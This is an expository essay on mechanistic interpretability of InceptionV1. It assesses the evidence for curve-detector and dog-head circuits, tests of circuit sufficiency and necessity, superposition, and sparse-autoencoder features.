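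A working hand-written version shows that its algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour tested, but not that the trained network uses that algorithm, let alone that it uses nothing else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that several circuits may implement the same behaviour, and that preserving one measure of behaviour can hide changes in others.

The gap is narrower for curve detectors than for the toy, because Olah read his algorithm from the trained weights rather than inventing it from the neurons' behaviour. In those weights, early curves along the arc excite the neuron and opposing ones inhibit it. So the weights show that the main wiring exists, and the rebuild shows that wiring of this kind can detect curves. Neither shows how much the many smaller weights contribute. The rebuild's weakness on colour and texture suggests that the explanation is missing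 something that matters on photographs, possibly in the smaller weights.

### Recomposition

Philosophers of science call this kind of rebuilding *recomposition*. Rabiza places the curve work in a tradition that explains a phenomenon by finding the parts that produce it and showing how they are organised. *Decomposition* breaks the mechanism into parts and operations, and *localization* matches each operation to a part. Recomposition, which the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat as an optional last stage, puts the parts back together as a working model.

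Rabiza reads the diagram of neuron families as the product of the first two stages and the hand-written network as the recomposition. Because the hand-written network closely resembles the original, he concludes that the decomposition "accurately reflects the mechanistic organization" of the circuit.

That is too strong if the resemblance is the only evidence, since the toy without inhibition would also resemble the toy with it. It is also hard to reconcile with the account of causation that Rabiza uses later in the same chapter, in which x causes y if an intervention on x changes y. The rebuild leaves every weight in InceptionV1 unchanged, so it is not an intervention on that network.

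Rabiza also discusses the requirement that a mechanistic explanation be complete, meaning that it leaves out no causally relevant part. He is concerned that neural networks are mathematical objects with no particular hardware, and he accepts explanations that omit the hardware as "mechanism sketches". The curve circuit is a more troublesome kind of sketch because it omits small weights that are part of the computation.

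### Testing sufficiency and necessity in the trained network

Researchers who study circuits in language models now usually measure sufficiency and necessity separately. Write $m(N)$ for how well the full network $N$ performs some task, and $K$ for the proposed circuit. Then

$$F = \frac{m(K\text{ alone})}{m(N)}, \qquad C = \frac{m(N\text{ without }K)}{m(N)}.$$

The circuit is *sufficient* if $F$ is close to 1 and *necessary* if $C$ is close to 0. "Without" means that the researcher *ablates* the relevant activations by setting them to zero, to their average, or to values from another input.

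A circuit can score well when tested on its own but badly when tested by removal. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted 16 circuits of 20 neurons each from a small language model and measured how well each one predicted a particular next word. Fourteen circuits reached at least 95% of the full model's score on their own, but removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the word's probability intact, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

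*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nearly the opposite pattern. The circuits that could do the task alone were often large, but cutting the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered the faithfulness score below 0.1 in all four models tested.

The hand-written network doesn't even measure $F$, because $K$ must consist of the trained network's own weights. The equivalent test for 3b:379 would keep its weights from lines and early curves, set all its other incoming weights to zero, and compare its responses to photographs before and after. This would show directly how much the small weights matter. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* similarly asks what justifies the choice of connections in the published diagram of a car detector, and how much of the neuron's original response pattern survives in the simplified circuit.

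To test necessity, a researcher would remove the weights from lines and early curves and check whether 3b:379 stops responding to curves. The researcher should repeat this with other weights as a control, since damage to any part of a network might lower a neuron's response. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a control of this kind, comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets.

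A negative result would be harder to interpret. If someone silenced all ten curve neurons in 3b and the circle detectors in 4a kept working, the circle detectors might never have relied on those neurons, or the extra curve detectors that Gorton found might carry enough information to make up for the loss. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, a network with redundant pathways can use a feature and still work without it. Necessity is therefore a poor requirement for counting a feature as part of the mechanism, though it is good evidence.

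### Edits, swaps and substitution

Predicting the effect of an edit is a stronger test, because rival explanations often imply different effects. Setting the toy detector's two negative weights to zero leaves its response to an arc at 2.5 but raises its response to the opposing arc from 0 to 0.5, and to the busy texture from 0.5 to 2.5. The detector without inhibition has no negative weights to remove, so this edit separates two explanations that clean drawings barely distinguish.

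The same edit to 3b:379 should bring back the echoes and strengthen its response to busy textures, while barely changing its response to curves at the preferred angle. If the edit had no effect, the inhibition must come mainly from somewhere other than the negative weights, however orderly they look. In his talk, Olah showed an edit to a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

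*Causal scrubbing* tests a whole explanation at once. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. If colour doesn't matter to an early curve detector, its output for a red rim should be interchangeable with its output for a blue rim of the same shape. Such pairs are easy to draw but much harder to find among photographs, because two photographs rarely differ in only one respect.

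Causal scrubbing is also a very high bar. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models trained to have few connections, so that people can read their circuits more easily. Even these circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. The researchers settled for replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations, and checked separately that removing the parts they claimed were relevant destroyed the model's performance. It would be surprising if the curve circuit, which is part of an ordinary network with many unexplained weights, passed a test that these circuits fail.

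The remaining option is to put the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the originals. Olah told 80,000 Hours that hand-written weights can be good enough to "splice" into a network and replace the part they explain, but he didn't say how accurate the network was afterwards. A useful measure would be the share of the lost accuracy that the replacements recover:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{hand-written}} - A_{\text{silenced}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{silenced}}}.$$

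If the network scored 70% originally, 66% with its curve neurons silenced and 69% with the hand-written ones (invented figures), the hand-written neurons would recover three-quarters of the drop. If silencing the original neurons lowered the score by only a tenth of a point, $R$, the fraction recovered, would mean very little.

Substituting the hand-written neurons into the model is a much harder test than showing them drawn curves, because they would have to work on photographs and produce outputs that later layers can use. Their weakness on colour and texture might well show up. But a high score would be evidence only of sufficiency, since later layers might still function with a detector that works differently from the original.

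A successful intervention can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* discusses a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024). A researcher transfers activity along one direction from one input to another, and the model's answer changes. The direction combines a component that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. The transfer connects the two, so it controls the answer without showing how the model normally produces it.

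## How does the network recognise a dog's head whichever way it faces?

A network can detect a curve at every angle with rotated copies of one detector, because a curve keeps its shape when the picture is rotated. But a dog's head changes its outline as the dog turns. In profile, the snout points left or right and only one eye is visible. Olah and colleagues believe that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines them. The circuit spans four layers, and they use it to explain how a network can build a detector that ignores a complicated change in its input.

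About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are kinds of dog, and many of the network's neurons detect dog-related features, including heads.

### Two mirrored pathways

Over three layers, the network has two matching pathways of neurons, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, neurons in one pathway inhibit those in the other. Both pathways excite later neurons, which therefore respond to a head facing either way. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah stated the assumption behind the inhibition: "A dog's head can only be facing left or right."

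Olah and colleagues call this pattern *unioning over cases*. The network detects each case separately, and a later neuron responds to any of them.

The main diagram of the circuit links to 14 neurons in an online tool for viewing InceptionV1's weights.

| Layer | Neurons in the diagram |
| --- | --- |
| 3b | 303, 404 |
| 4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 |
| 4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 |
| 4c | 254, 407 |

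The real circuit seems more complicated than three layers of separate pathways followed by a union. In a second diagram, which shows the union, Olah and colleagues link neuron 4b:418 to four neurons in 4a. Two of these, 4a:222 and 4a:308, also appear in a third diagram with 4b:429 and 4b:443, which each detect a head with the neck on one side. So 4b appears to contain neurons for each direction as well as at least one that responds to both.

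The union diagram also has four inputs, although the simple account has only two cases. Olah and colleagues mention in their article on equivariance that the same dog-head features come in long-snouted and short-snouted versions, which might explain the extra inputs.

By Szegedy and colleagues' channel counts, all six neurons in 4b also come from the layer's 5x5 branch (channels 384 to 447), which supplies only an eighth of the layer. This agrees with later work by Bozoukov, who found that features in the 5x5 branches of 4b and 4c mostly concern the direction an animal faces or its position in the picture. The agreement is suggestive but not a proper test, because the group did not pick the six neurons at random.

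These neurons' weights are also harder to interpret because the neurons are in the 5x5 branch, which compresses about 500 channels from 4a into a bottleneck of 24. This is even narrower than the 32-channel bottleneck that feeds the curve detectors. As in the curve circuit, a negative multiplied-out weight between the two pathways therefore doesn't prove that one actively suppresses the other.

### Where the head has to be

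Each connection is a grid of weights, so it can specify where one thing should be relative to another. A dog facing right has its head at the right-hand end of its neck. In a later talk, Olah showed the weights connecting a detector for right-facing, long-snouted heads to a detector for a head with a neck. The first detector excites the second only on the side where the head should be.

The detector for the opposite direction needs the same grid flipped left to right. If $m(a)$ is the mirror image of detector $a$, and $i$ and $j$ are the horizontal and vertical positions in the grid, perfect mirror symmetry would mean

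$$W_{m(a)\to m(b)}(-i,j) = W_{a\to b}(i,j).$$

This is the same kind of equivariance as in the curve circuit, but with reflection instead of rotation. Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies of neurons become less prominent in the middle layers, while horizontally flipped pairs become common. This makes sense because photographs show many animals facing left and right but few upside down. Their examples of flipped pairs include neurons that detect dog snouts, S-shaped curves and a human beside an animal.

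The human-and-animal pair uses position much as the head-and-neck detectors do. One neuron detects a human on the left and an animal on the right, and the other detects the reverse. Human detectors in the previous layer excite each neuron on its human side and inhibit it on its animal side. Other neurons, mostly dog detectors, excite it on the animal side and inhibit it on the human side. The evidence that these grids specify a side is therefore not limited to dog heads.

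For a neuron that responds to both directions, the mirror image of the neuron is the neuron itself. Setting $m(b)=b$ in the formula gives

$$W_{m(a)\to b}(-i,j) = W_{a\to b}(i,j),$$

so the grid from the left-facing detector should be a flipped copy of the grid from the right-facing one. Olah and colleagues show weights that flip in this way.

The two grids don't both peak in the middle. Olah and colleagues found that the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so that the two snouts can meet at the same point. An example with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose each earlier detector fires at the middle of the head, and the snout is one grid position away. The middle row of each grid could be:

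| Earlier detector | Two left | One left | Centre | One right | Two right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-facing head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Right-facing head | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a left-facing dog's snout is at the centre, the middle of its head is one position to the right and contributes 3. A right-facing dog with its snout in the same place has the middle of its head one position to the left, which also contributes 3. The neuron therefore responds most strongly at the snout in both cases.

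Because the snouts are lined up, a later neuron can detect, say, a tongue just below the snout at one position, whichever way the dog faces. If both grids peaked at the centre instead, the dog-head neuron would respond most strongly at the middle of the head, with the snout to the left for some dogs and to the right for others. The later neuron would then need information about which way the dog was facing.

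### What mutual inhibition does

Suppose $l$ and $r$ are the strengths of the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and each pathway inhibits the other with weight $w$. Leaving out position and biases, a single step of the circuit followed by the union is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - w\,r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - w\,l), \qquad \text{output} = L + R.$$

For one clear head facing left, $l=1$ and $r=0$. Then $L=1$, while the negative value in the right-facing pathway becomes zero, so the output is 1 whatever $w$ is. If a left-facing head and a right-facing head are both present at full strength, each pathway gives $1-w$, and the output is $2(1-w)$ for any $w$ between 0 and 1.

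| Inhibition $w$ | Output for one head | Output for both heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the neuron adds up the evidence. At $w=0.5$ it computes a logical OR, responding the same to one head as to two. At $w=1$ it computes an exclusive or (XOR), responding only when exactly one of the two heads is present. Any inhibition between the pathways would move the circuit towards XOR. Olah and colleagues say it has "some XOR like properties", but they don't give a value that would show how far it moves in that direction.

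They say the purpose of the inhibition is to sharpen the contrast between the two directions. While both pathways stay above zero, one step changes the difference and the sum of their values as follows:

$$L - R = (1+w)(l-r), \qquad L + R = (1-w)(l+r).$$

Suppose the evidence is ambiguous, with $l=1$, $r=0.8$ and $w=0.5$. After one step, the values are 0.6 and 0.3, so the left-facing pathway is twice as strong as the right-facing one. After another step, they are 0.45 and 0. A small difference has become a clear decision in two layers, which is a good reason to inhibit at every step instead of just once. The winning signal has also weakened, so a real network would need larger positive weights or extra evidence at each layer to keep it strong.

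This scheme can fail when a dog looks straight at the camera. The dog's head might excite both pathways about equally, for example with $l=r=0.6$. The output is then 1.2 without inhibition, 0.6 at $w=0.5$ and zero at $w=1$. A circuit that computed a strict XOR would therefore miss one of the most common poses in photographs of pets. For the later neurons to be fully pose-invariant, either the inhibition must be partial or something outside the two pathways must detect heads seen from the front. The published account of the circuit describes only the left and right cases.

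An image of two dogs touching noses would test the inhibition. Their snouts meet at one point, with a head on either side. In the example grids above, this arrangement excites the neuron from both directions at once. With no inhibition, the neuron should respond about twice as strongly as it does to one dog. With strong inhibition, it should respond less than it does to one dog, provided that the inhibitory weights reach from one head to the other.

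### Separate cases or a jumble of parts

The network could have recognised dogs facing either way with a neuron that simply responds to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its receptive field, largely regardless of their arrangement. Nothing earlier in the network would then need to detect direction. Olah and colleagues contrast the circuit with this kind of detector, and they were somewhat surprised that training could produce the more elaborate solution.

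To see how the two differ, suppose a head consists of just an eye and a snout, each on the left or the right. A right-facing head has the eye on the left and the snout on the right. Each detector below adds up the parts it looks for and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both parts are present.

| Picture | Two cases, then a union | Jumble of parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye on the left, snout on the right | 1 | 1 |
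| Snout on the left, eye on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Eye and snout both on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Snout alone | 0 | 0 |

Only the third picture separates the two explanations, and photographs of dogs almost never show that arrangement. A researcher who looked only at photographs could easily mistake one kind of detector for the other, so images of scrambled heads would be a better test.

The real network probably does some of both. In a side note, Olah and colleagues say that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways, without passing through the left-facing and right-facing neurons. We can add such a pathway to the toy by giving the jumble detector $J$ a weight $d$:

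$$\text{output} = L + R + d\,J.$$

A proper head then scores $1+d$ and a scrambled one scores $d$. If $d$ is 0.25, the neuron responds to a scrambled head a fifth as strongly as to a proper one. If $d$ is 1, the scrambled head gets half the response, and describing the neuron mainly as a union of two cases would be misleading. The side note doesn't give the strength of the direct pathways. Attribution could estimate it by splitting the response to many photographs between the neurons that detect direction and those that detect parts.

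A plausible reason for the network to keep the directions separate is that its head-and-neck detectors depend on which way a head faces. That direction determines which side the neck should be on. Once the network has direction-specific detectors for this purpose, combining them into a pose-invariant neuron requires little extra. This would explain why both kinds of neuron appear in 4b, but the published work does not test it.

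### Responding to several cases without being polysemantic

Olah and colleagues call a neuron *multifaceted* if it responds to several different cases, and "polysemantic" only if those cases are unrelated. Neuron 4e:55, for example, is polysemantic because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. By this definition, a pose-invariant dog-head detector is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the left-facing and right-facing heads it responds to are views of the same kind of object.

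The definition depends on what counts as unrelated, but that need not be only a matter of human opinion, because the dog-head circuit has some structure that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a dog. The left-facing case is roughly a mirror image of the right-facing one, the weights flip to match, and the two grids line up the snouts. No simple transformation turns a cat's face into the front of a car, so we wouldn't expect the weights into 4e:55 to have a matching symmetry. A list of the largest positive weights might not show this difference, since both kinds of neuron would receive excitation from several different detectors.

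If a neuron represents "dog's head", later neurons should be able to use a strong response in the same way whichever direction the head faces. But neurons that follow a polysemantic one need other information to distinguish a response to a cat from a response to a car. A single neuron can be both pose-invariant and polysemantic, since some dog detectors in 4d also carry information about cars.

### Is 4b:409 a dog-head detector?

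In his 2020 talk, Olah concluded that neuron 4b:409 detects "something more like a dog head". He took the arrangement of snout, eyes and fur in its feature visualization as evidence that it doesn't just detect snouts or fur.

That wording is suitably cautious. A visualization of a pure snout detector should show snouts without consistently placed eyes, and one of a pure fur detector should show fur without snouts or consistently placed eyes. But 4a:143 seems mainly to detect fur, and its single visualization also looks like part of a dog's head. A diverse set of visualizations for 4b:409, together with photographs from every level of activation, would make the case much stronger.

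The evidence in the talk also concerns only whether the neuron detects heads, not whether its response stays the same as the head turns. A detector for right-facing heads would pass the same test, since its visualization would contain a snout, eyes and fur in a consistent arrangement too.

*Zoom In* discusses a neuron that Olah and colleagues believe is pose-invariant, but the text doesn't give its number. It may not be 4b:409, which appears in the circuit diagram. They say that the unnumbered neuron's feature visualization shows impossible but informative geometry, and that photographs support their interpretation. A neuron that detects the union of left-facing and right-facing heads could produce impossible geometry if the optimiser merged the two. In the toy circuit, adding a second full-strength head raises the output only when $w$ is below 0.5. If the picture merges two heads at one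 position, the inhibition is probably too weak for a strict XOR.

The essay treats agreement between feature visualization and photographs as a strong argument. In his later talk, however, Olah says that feature visualizations serve mainly as suggestive variable names and are not decisive, and that anyone who wants to be confident should investigate in as much detail as the group did for curve detectors. The dog-head neurons have not been investigated in that much detail.

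### Testing with a 3D model

Olah and colleagues suggest testing dog-head detectors by rendering a 3D model of a head from different angles, but they report no results from such a test.

A 3D model would let the researcher change the parts of a head separately, so it could also settle the dispute about 4b:409. The three explanations predict different responses:

| Rendered picture | Head detector | Snout detector | Head-fur detector |
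| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete head | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Snout alone | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Head with the snout removed | Reduced | Weak | Strong |
| Complete head made of smooth plastic | Reduced | Depends on the snout's texture | Weak |
| Ball covered in fur from a dog's head | Weak | Weak | Strong |

The researcher could then turn the complete head from one profile to the other and plot a tuning curve for each neuron. Neurons in the two pathways should peak at opposite ends of the rotation. A fully pose-invariant neuron should respond about equally throughout. If the pathways it depends on strongly inhibit each other, its response should dip when the head faces the camera.

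As with drawn curves, a weak response to a plastic head might only mean that the picture looked unnatural. Comparing responses to one rendered head at different angles is a cleaner test, because the head looks about equally artificial at every angle.

### Removing a head-and-neck detector

In the most direct test of the circuit, from Olah's 2020 talk, the network misclassified right-facing animals after an edit removed its detector for right-facing heads with necks.

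This result is better evidence than any number of photographs that the network handles each direction separately. If the network relied only on eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, removing a neuron would not affect one direction in particular. Removing the neuron also shows that it affects the network's final answer, which neither feature visualization nor the weights can show alone.

The slide gives no figures, however. It doesn't state how many images Olah tried, how often the network had classified them correctly before the edit, or what happened to animals facing left. The comparison with left-facing animals is crucial, because removing any useful neuron might cause some mistakes. Mirrored copies of the same photographs would be a good control, since they have the same animals, fur and backgrounds. If $A$ is the network's accuracy before the removal and $A'$ its accuracy afterwards,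 the effect specific to right-facing animals is

$$D = (A_{\text{right}} - A'_{\text{right}}) - (A_{\text{left}} - A'_{\text{left}}).$$

Suppose accuracy starts at 80% in both directions, and the removal lowers it to 60% for right-facing animals and 78% for their mirror images. Then $D$ is 18 percentage points, which would strongly support Olah's explanation. If both fell to 60%, $D$ would be zero, and the neuron would just be generally useful. (These figures are invented.)

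The slide also refers to "animals" rather than dogs. Perhaps Olah used the word loosely, or perhaps the detector also responds to other animals with similar heads and necks. If it does, "dog head and neck" is too narrow a label, although the account of left and right could still be correct.

Even a large effect would leave other parts of the account untested. The head-and-neck detectors in the essay's diagram are in 4b, the same layer as 4b:418, the pose-invariant neuron that combines the two directions. Neurons in the same layer don't feed each other, so if Olah removed one of those detectors, the edit could not have affected 4b:418. It would test whether the network uses a direction-specific neuron, but not how the network builds 4b:418.

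A researcher could test the union by silencing the right-facing head detectors in 4a and measuring 4b:418 directly. The unit should still respond to left-facing heads but stop responding to right-facing ones, apart from whatever the direct pathways contribute.

The same experiment could test the mutual inhibition. Suppose a right-facing head gives $r=1$ and weak evidence for the opposite direction, $l=0.3$, and that $w=0.5$. Normally the left-facing neuron in the next layer is silent, because $0.3-0.5$ is negative. With the right-facing input removed, it should rise to 0.3. If it stays silent, either the inhibition comes from somewhere else or the bottleneck's ReLU is blocking its effect.

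### Evidence from features in 4b and 4c

Bozoukov provided some independent support in 2025. He trained sparse autoencoders on layers 4a to 4e and looked for connections between the features they learned. To trace a connection, he ablated the activity at the position most related to a feature, found the position in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature there that matched it best.

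In one of Bozoukov's examples, two features in layer 4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, connect to a single feature in 4c. This looks like a union of the two cases, found using features instead of hand-picked neurons. The 4c feature then connects to three features in the next layer, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to detect dogs' legs.

This is only partial support, because Bozoukov describes the 4c feature in two ways. In the caption to his diagram, he says that it detects animals' faces, but in the text he says that it detects particular animals near the bottom of the image. If the second description is right, the feature combines the two directions but also depends on the animal's position, so it is some way from being a pose-invariant head detector. His diagram also shows one example of excitation, which is no evidence of whether the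 two directions inhibit each other.

### How the evidence compares with that for curves

The OpenAI group published far fewer tests of dog-head detectors than of curve detectors.

| Test | Curve detectors | Dog-head detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualization | Many images, including diverse sets | Images for individual neurons, one with impossible geometry |
| Photographs | More than 800, labelled blind for one neuron | Selected examples, with no counts |
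| Synthetic stimuli | Drawings that vary in angle, curvature and colour | Suggested use of a 3D model, with no results |
| Tuning curves | Measured for the whole family | None published |
| Weights into the neuron | Traced back to the first layer | Outlined over four layers |
| Use by later neurons | Circles, spirals and other curved shapes | Direction-specific heads feed head-and-neck and pose-invariant neurons |
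| Rebuilding by hand | Five layers with about 50,000 parameters | Not attempted in the published work |
| Removing a neuron | Not one of the seven arguments | One reported edit, with no figures |

The published numbers for the dog-head circuit identify its neurons and layers. They don't include how often the neurons fire, how their responses change with the angle of the head, or how strongly the pathways inhibit each other. The diagrams do link to the weights, so other researchers could calculate some of these quantities.

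In March 2020, Olah and colleagues said they planned to analyse the circuit in depth in a future article and test their theory by editing the weights. None of the nine articles Distill lists in the series is devoted to the dog-head circuit, though two are devoted to curves. The December 2020 article on equivariance covers the circuit only briefly, with the diagram of the flipped weights.

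## What if a neuron responds to more than one thing?

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the three share some subtle property that people overlook, because the neuron's feature visualizations show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common.

Polysemantic neurons like this one make circuits much harder to read. A weight between two pure neurons links one feature to another. If both neurons have five meanings, the weight represents 5 × 5 = 25 possible links, which a researcher can't examine one at a time. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might help detect cats or cars, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would find a way to "unfold" a network into one with only pure neurons,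 or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

Layer 4c contains a car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than building another pure car detector.

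Olah and colleagues call this mixing of a car feature into dog neurons *superposition*. The pure car neuron is important evidence because it shows that the network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. They think the mixing frees neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They don't report how many dog neurons carry the car feature, or how strongly.

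A toy version shows how later layers could still detect the car. Suppose $n$ neurons each detect a different dog feature, and a car raises all of their outputs by $1/\sqrt n$. A later neuron adds up the outputs, giving each a weight of $1/\sqrt n$. Its input is then

$$\text{car: } n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1, \qquad \text{one dog feature at full strength: } \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

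With 100 neurons, a car contributes 1 and a single dog feature contributes only 0.1. But a real dog would probably excite several of these neurons. Ten dog features at full strength would also contribute 1, so the later neuron would respond to that dog as strongly as to a car unless something else inhibited it.

### How a layer can hold more features than neurons

A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. However, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks use this extra room. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $\mathbf w_i$ of length 1, the layer's activity is $\sum_i x_i\mathbf w_i$. Reading feature $j$ back along its own direction gives

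$$\mathbf w_j\cdot\sum_i x_i\mathbf w_i = x_j + \sum_{i\neq j} x_i\,(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf w_j).$$

The last sum is *interference* from the other features. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, and small if they are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones, in directions at right angles. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

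Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. The table shows what we would read along each direction, going round from A to E.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU leaves only A in the first row. In the second row, the same step removes A and C and leaves B, which isn't present. The arrangement therefore works for features that rarely occur together but can fail badly for those that often do. Cars and dogs are good candidates for sharing because most ImageNet photographs have one main object.

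The experiment also suggests why some neurons are pure and others are not. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, while the shortage of neurons encourages features to share them. Both pure and polysemantic neurons formed in the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One difference is that the two stored numbers in the toy can be negative, but a neuron's output in InceptionV1 can't, so two of its neurons couldn't store features in a pentagon.

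### Recovering the features

If a layer stores features in superposition, looking at single neurons is the wrong way to find them. Mathematicians have long known that a list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most of its entries are zero. A sparse autoencoder relies on a similar assumption when it rewrites a layer's activity $\mathbf x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a *dictionary*:

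$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf x+c_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i.$$

Here, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf d_i$ is its direction, and $\mathbf e_i$ and $c_i$ are the weights and bias that compute its strength. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\lVert\mathbf d_i\rVert.$$

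The first term increases with reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, increases when more features are used or when they are used more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

The L1 penalty can separate two meanings of one neuron. Suppose a double-curve neuron outputs 10 for both a left curve and a right curve, while a second neuron outputs 10 for the left curve only. The activity is (10, 10) for a left curve and (10, 0) for a right one. Two dictionaries reconstruct both perfectly:

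| Dictionary | Penalty for a left curve | Penalty for a right curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature per neuron: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 20λ | 10λ |
| One feature per curve: (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 14.1λ | 10λ |

The second needs fewer resources, so training should favour it. The strength of its right-curve feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two neurons' outputs. This is 0 for a left curve and 10 for a right one, even though neither neuron responds only to right curves. A layer could use this method to represent a curve at an angle for which it has no dedicated neuron.

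### The missing curve detectors

Gorton applied this method to InceptionV1 in 2024. The autoencoders covered the five early-vision layers, with twice as many features as input channels in conv2d0, four times as many in the next two layers and eight times as many in 3a and 3b. Gorton sampled 10 positions from each ImageNet training image and trained on 5 billion activity vectors, which took about 500 passes through the data. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce little activity, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

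To save computing time, the autoencoders for 3a and 3b each covered a single branch. In 3b this was the 5x5 branch, where all the known curve detectors are. That branch has 96 channels, and its autoencoder has 768 features.

Some of the new features look simpler than the neurons that contribute most to them. The OpenAI group could not categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1, which the autoencoder splits into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. Neuron 376 of 3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries at the same angle. Gorton checked features like these using feature visualizations and images from ten levels of activation, so the interpretations still depend on one person's judgement.

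Gorton tested the curve features more objectively, using the same kind of drawn curves as *Curve Detectors*. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly at angles between the neurons' peaks.

The OpenAI group had already found that double-curve neurons help fill these gaps, and suspected that such neurons were polysemantic. Gorton looked at one of them, 3b:359. The three features with the largest weights on it were a detector for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both.

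Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

The trend fits Gorton's suspicion, but the toy example shows that the penalty is designed to produce part of this trend. The split is better evidence. If the other neurons in the branch responded the same way to both curves, the branch's activity would be the same for both and no dictionary could separate them. So the branch contains the information needed to tell the two curves apart, though later layers may not use it.

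We could check by reading the weights out of a feature, just as the OpenAI group did for neurons. If $W_n(p)$ is the weight from neuron $n$ to a later neuron at grid position $p$, and $d_{i,n}$ is neuron $n$'s share of feature $i$, the feature's own grid is

$$W_i(p)=\sum_n d_{i,n}\,W_n(p).$$

If the network uses the new curve features as curve detectors, their grids for a circle detector in 4a should be positive at the missing angles around the ring. Finding this would be strong evidence, but Gorton's paper doesn't include such a test.

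Even these grids could mislead. A car feature that shares neurons with dog features also shares their connections to later dog detectors, whether or not those connections do anything useful for cars. Olah, Turner and Conerly have come to see such *interference weights* as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025). Replacing neurons with features therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of the 25 connections.

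### Selected examples and divided features

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report based on examples. Gorton believes these examples represent a more general trend, but doesn't try to show this systematically. So we don't know what share of polysemantic neurons the method can split, or how many of the 768 features in 3b make sense to a person.

Gorton's decision to train on single branches also rested on a doubtful assumption, that each feature would stay within the branch whose grids suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on all of 3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5x5 branch, which has a fifth of the layer's neurons, had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none.

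Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5x5 branch, which agrees with the earlier finding that curve neurons cluster there. The original curve results therefore still hold, but an autoencoder that covers only one branch will miss some features that combine neurons from several branches.

### What this means for the claims of 2020

*Zoom In*'s claim that the curve neurons "jointly span the full range of orientations" is too strong for the ten neurons alone. The layer as a whole comes closer, partly through combinations of neurons. The original method studied neurons one at a time and wasn't designed to find these combinations.

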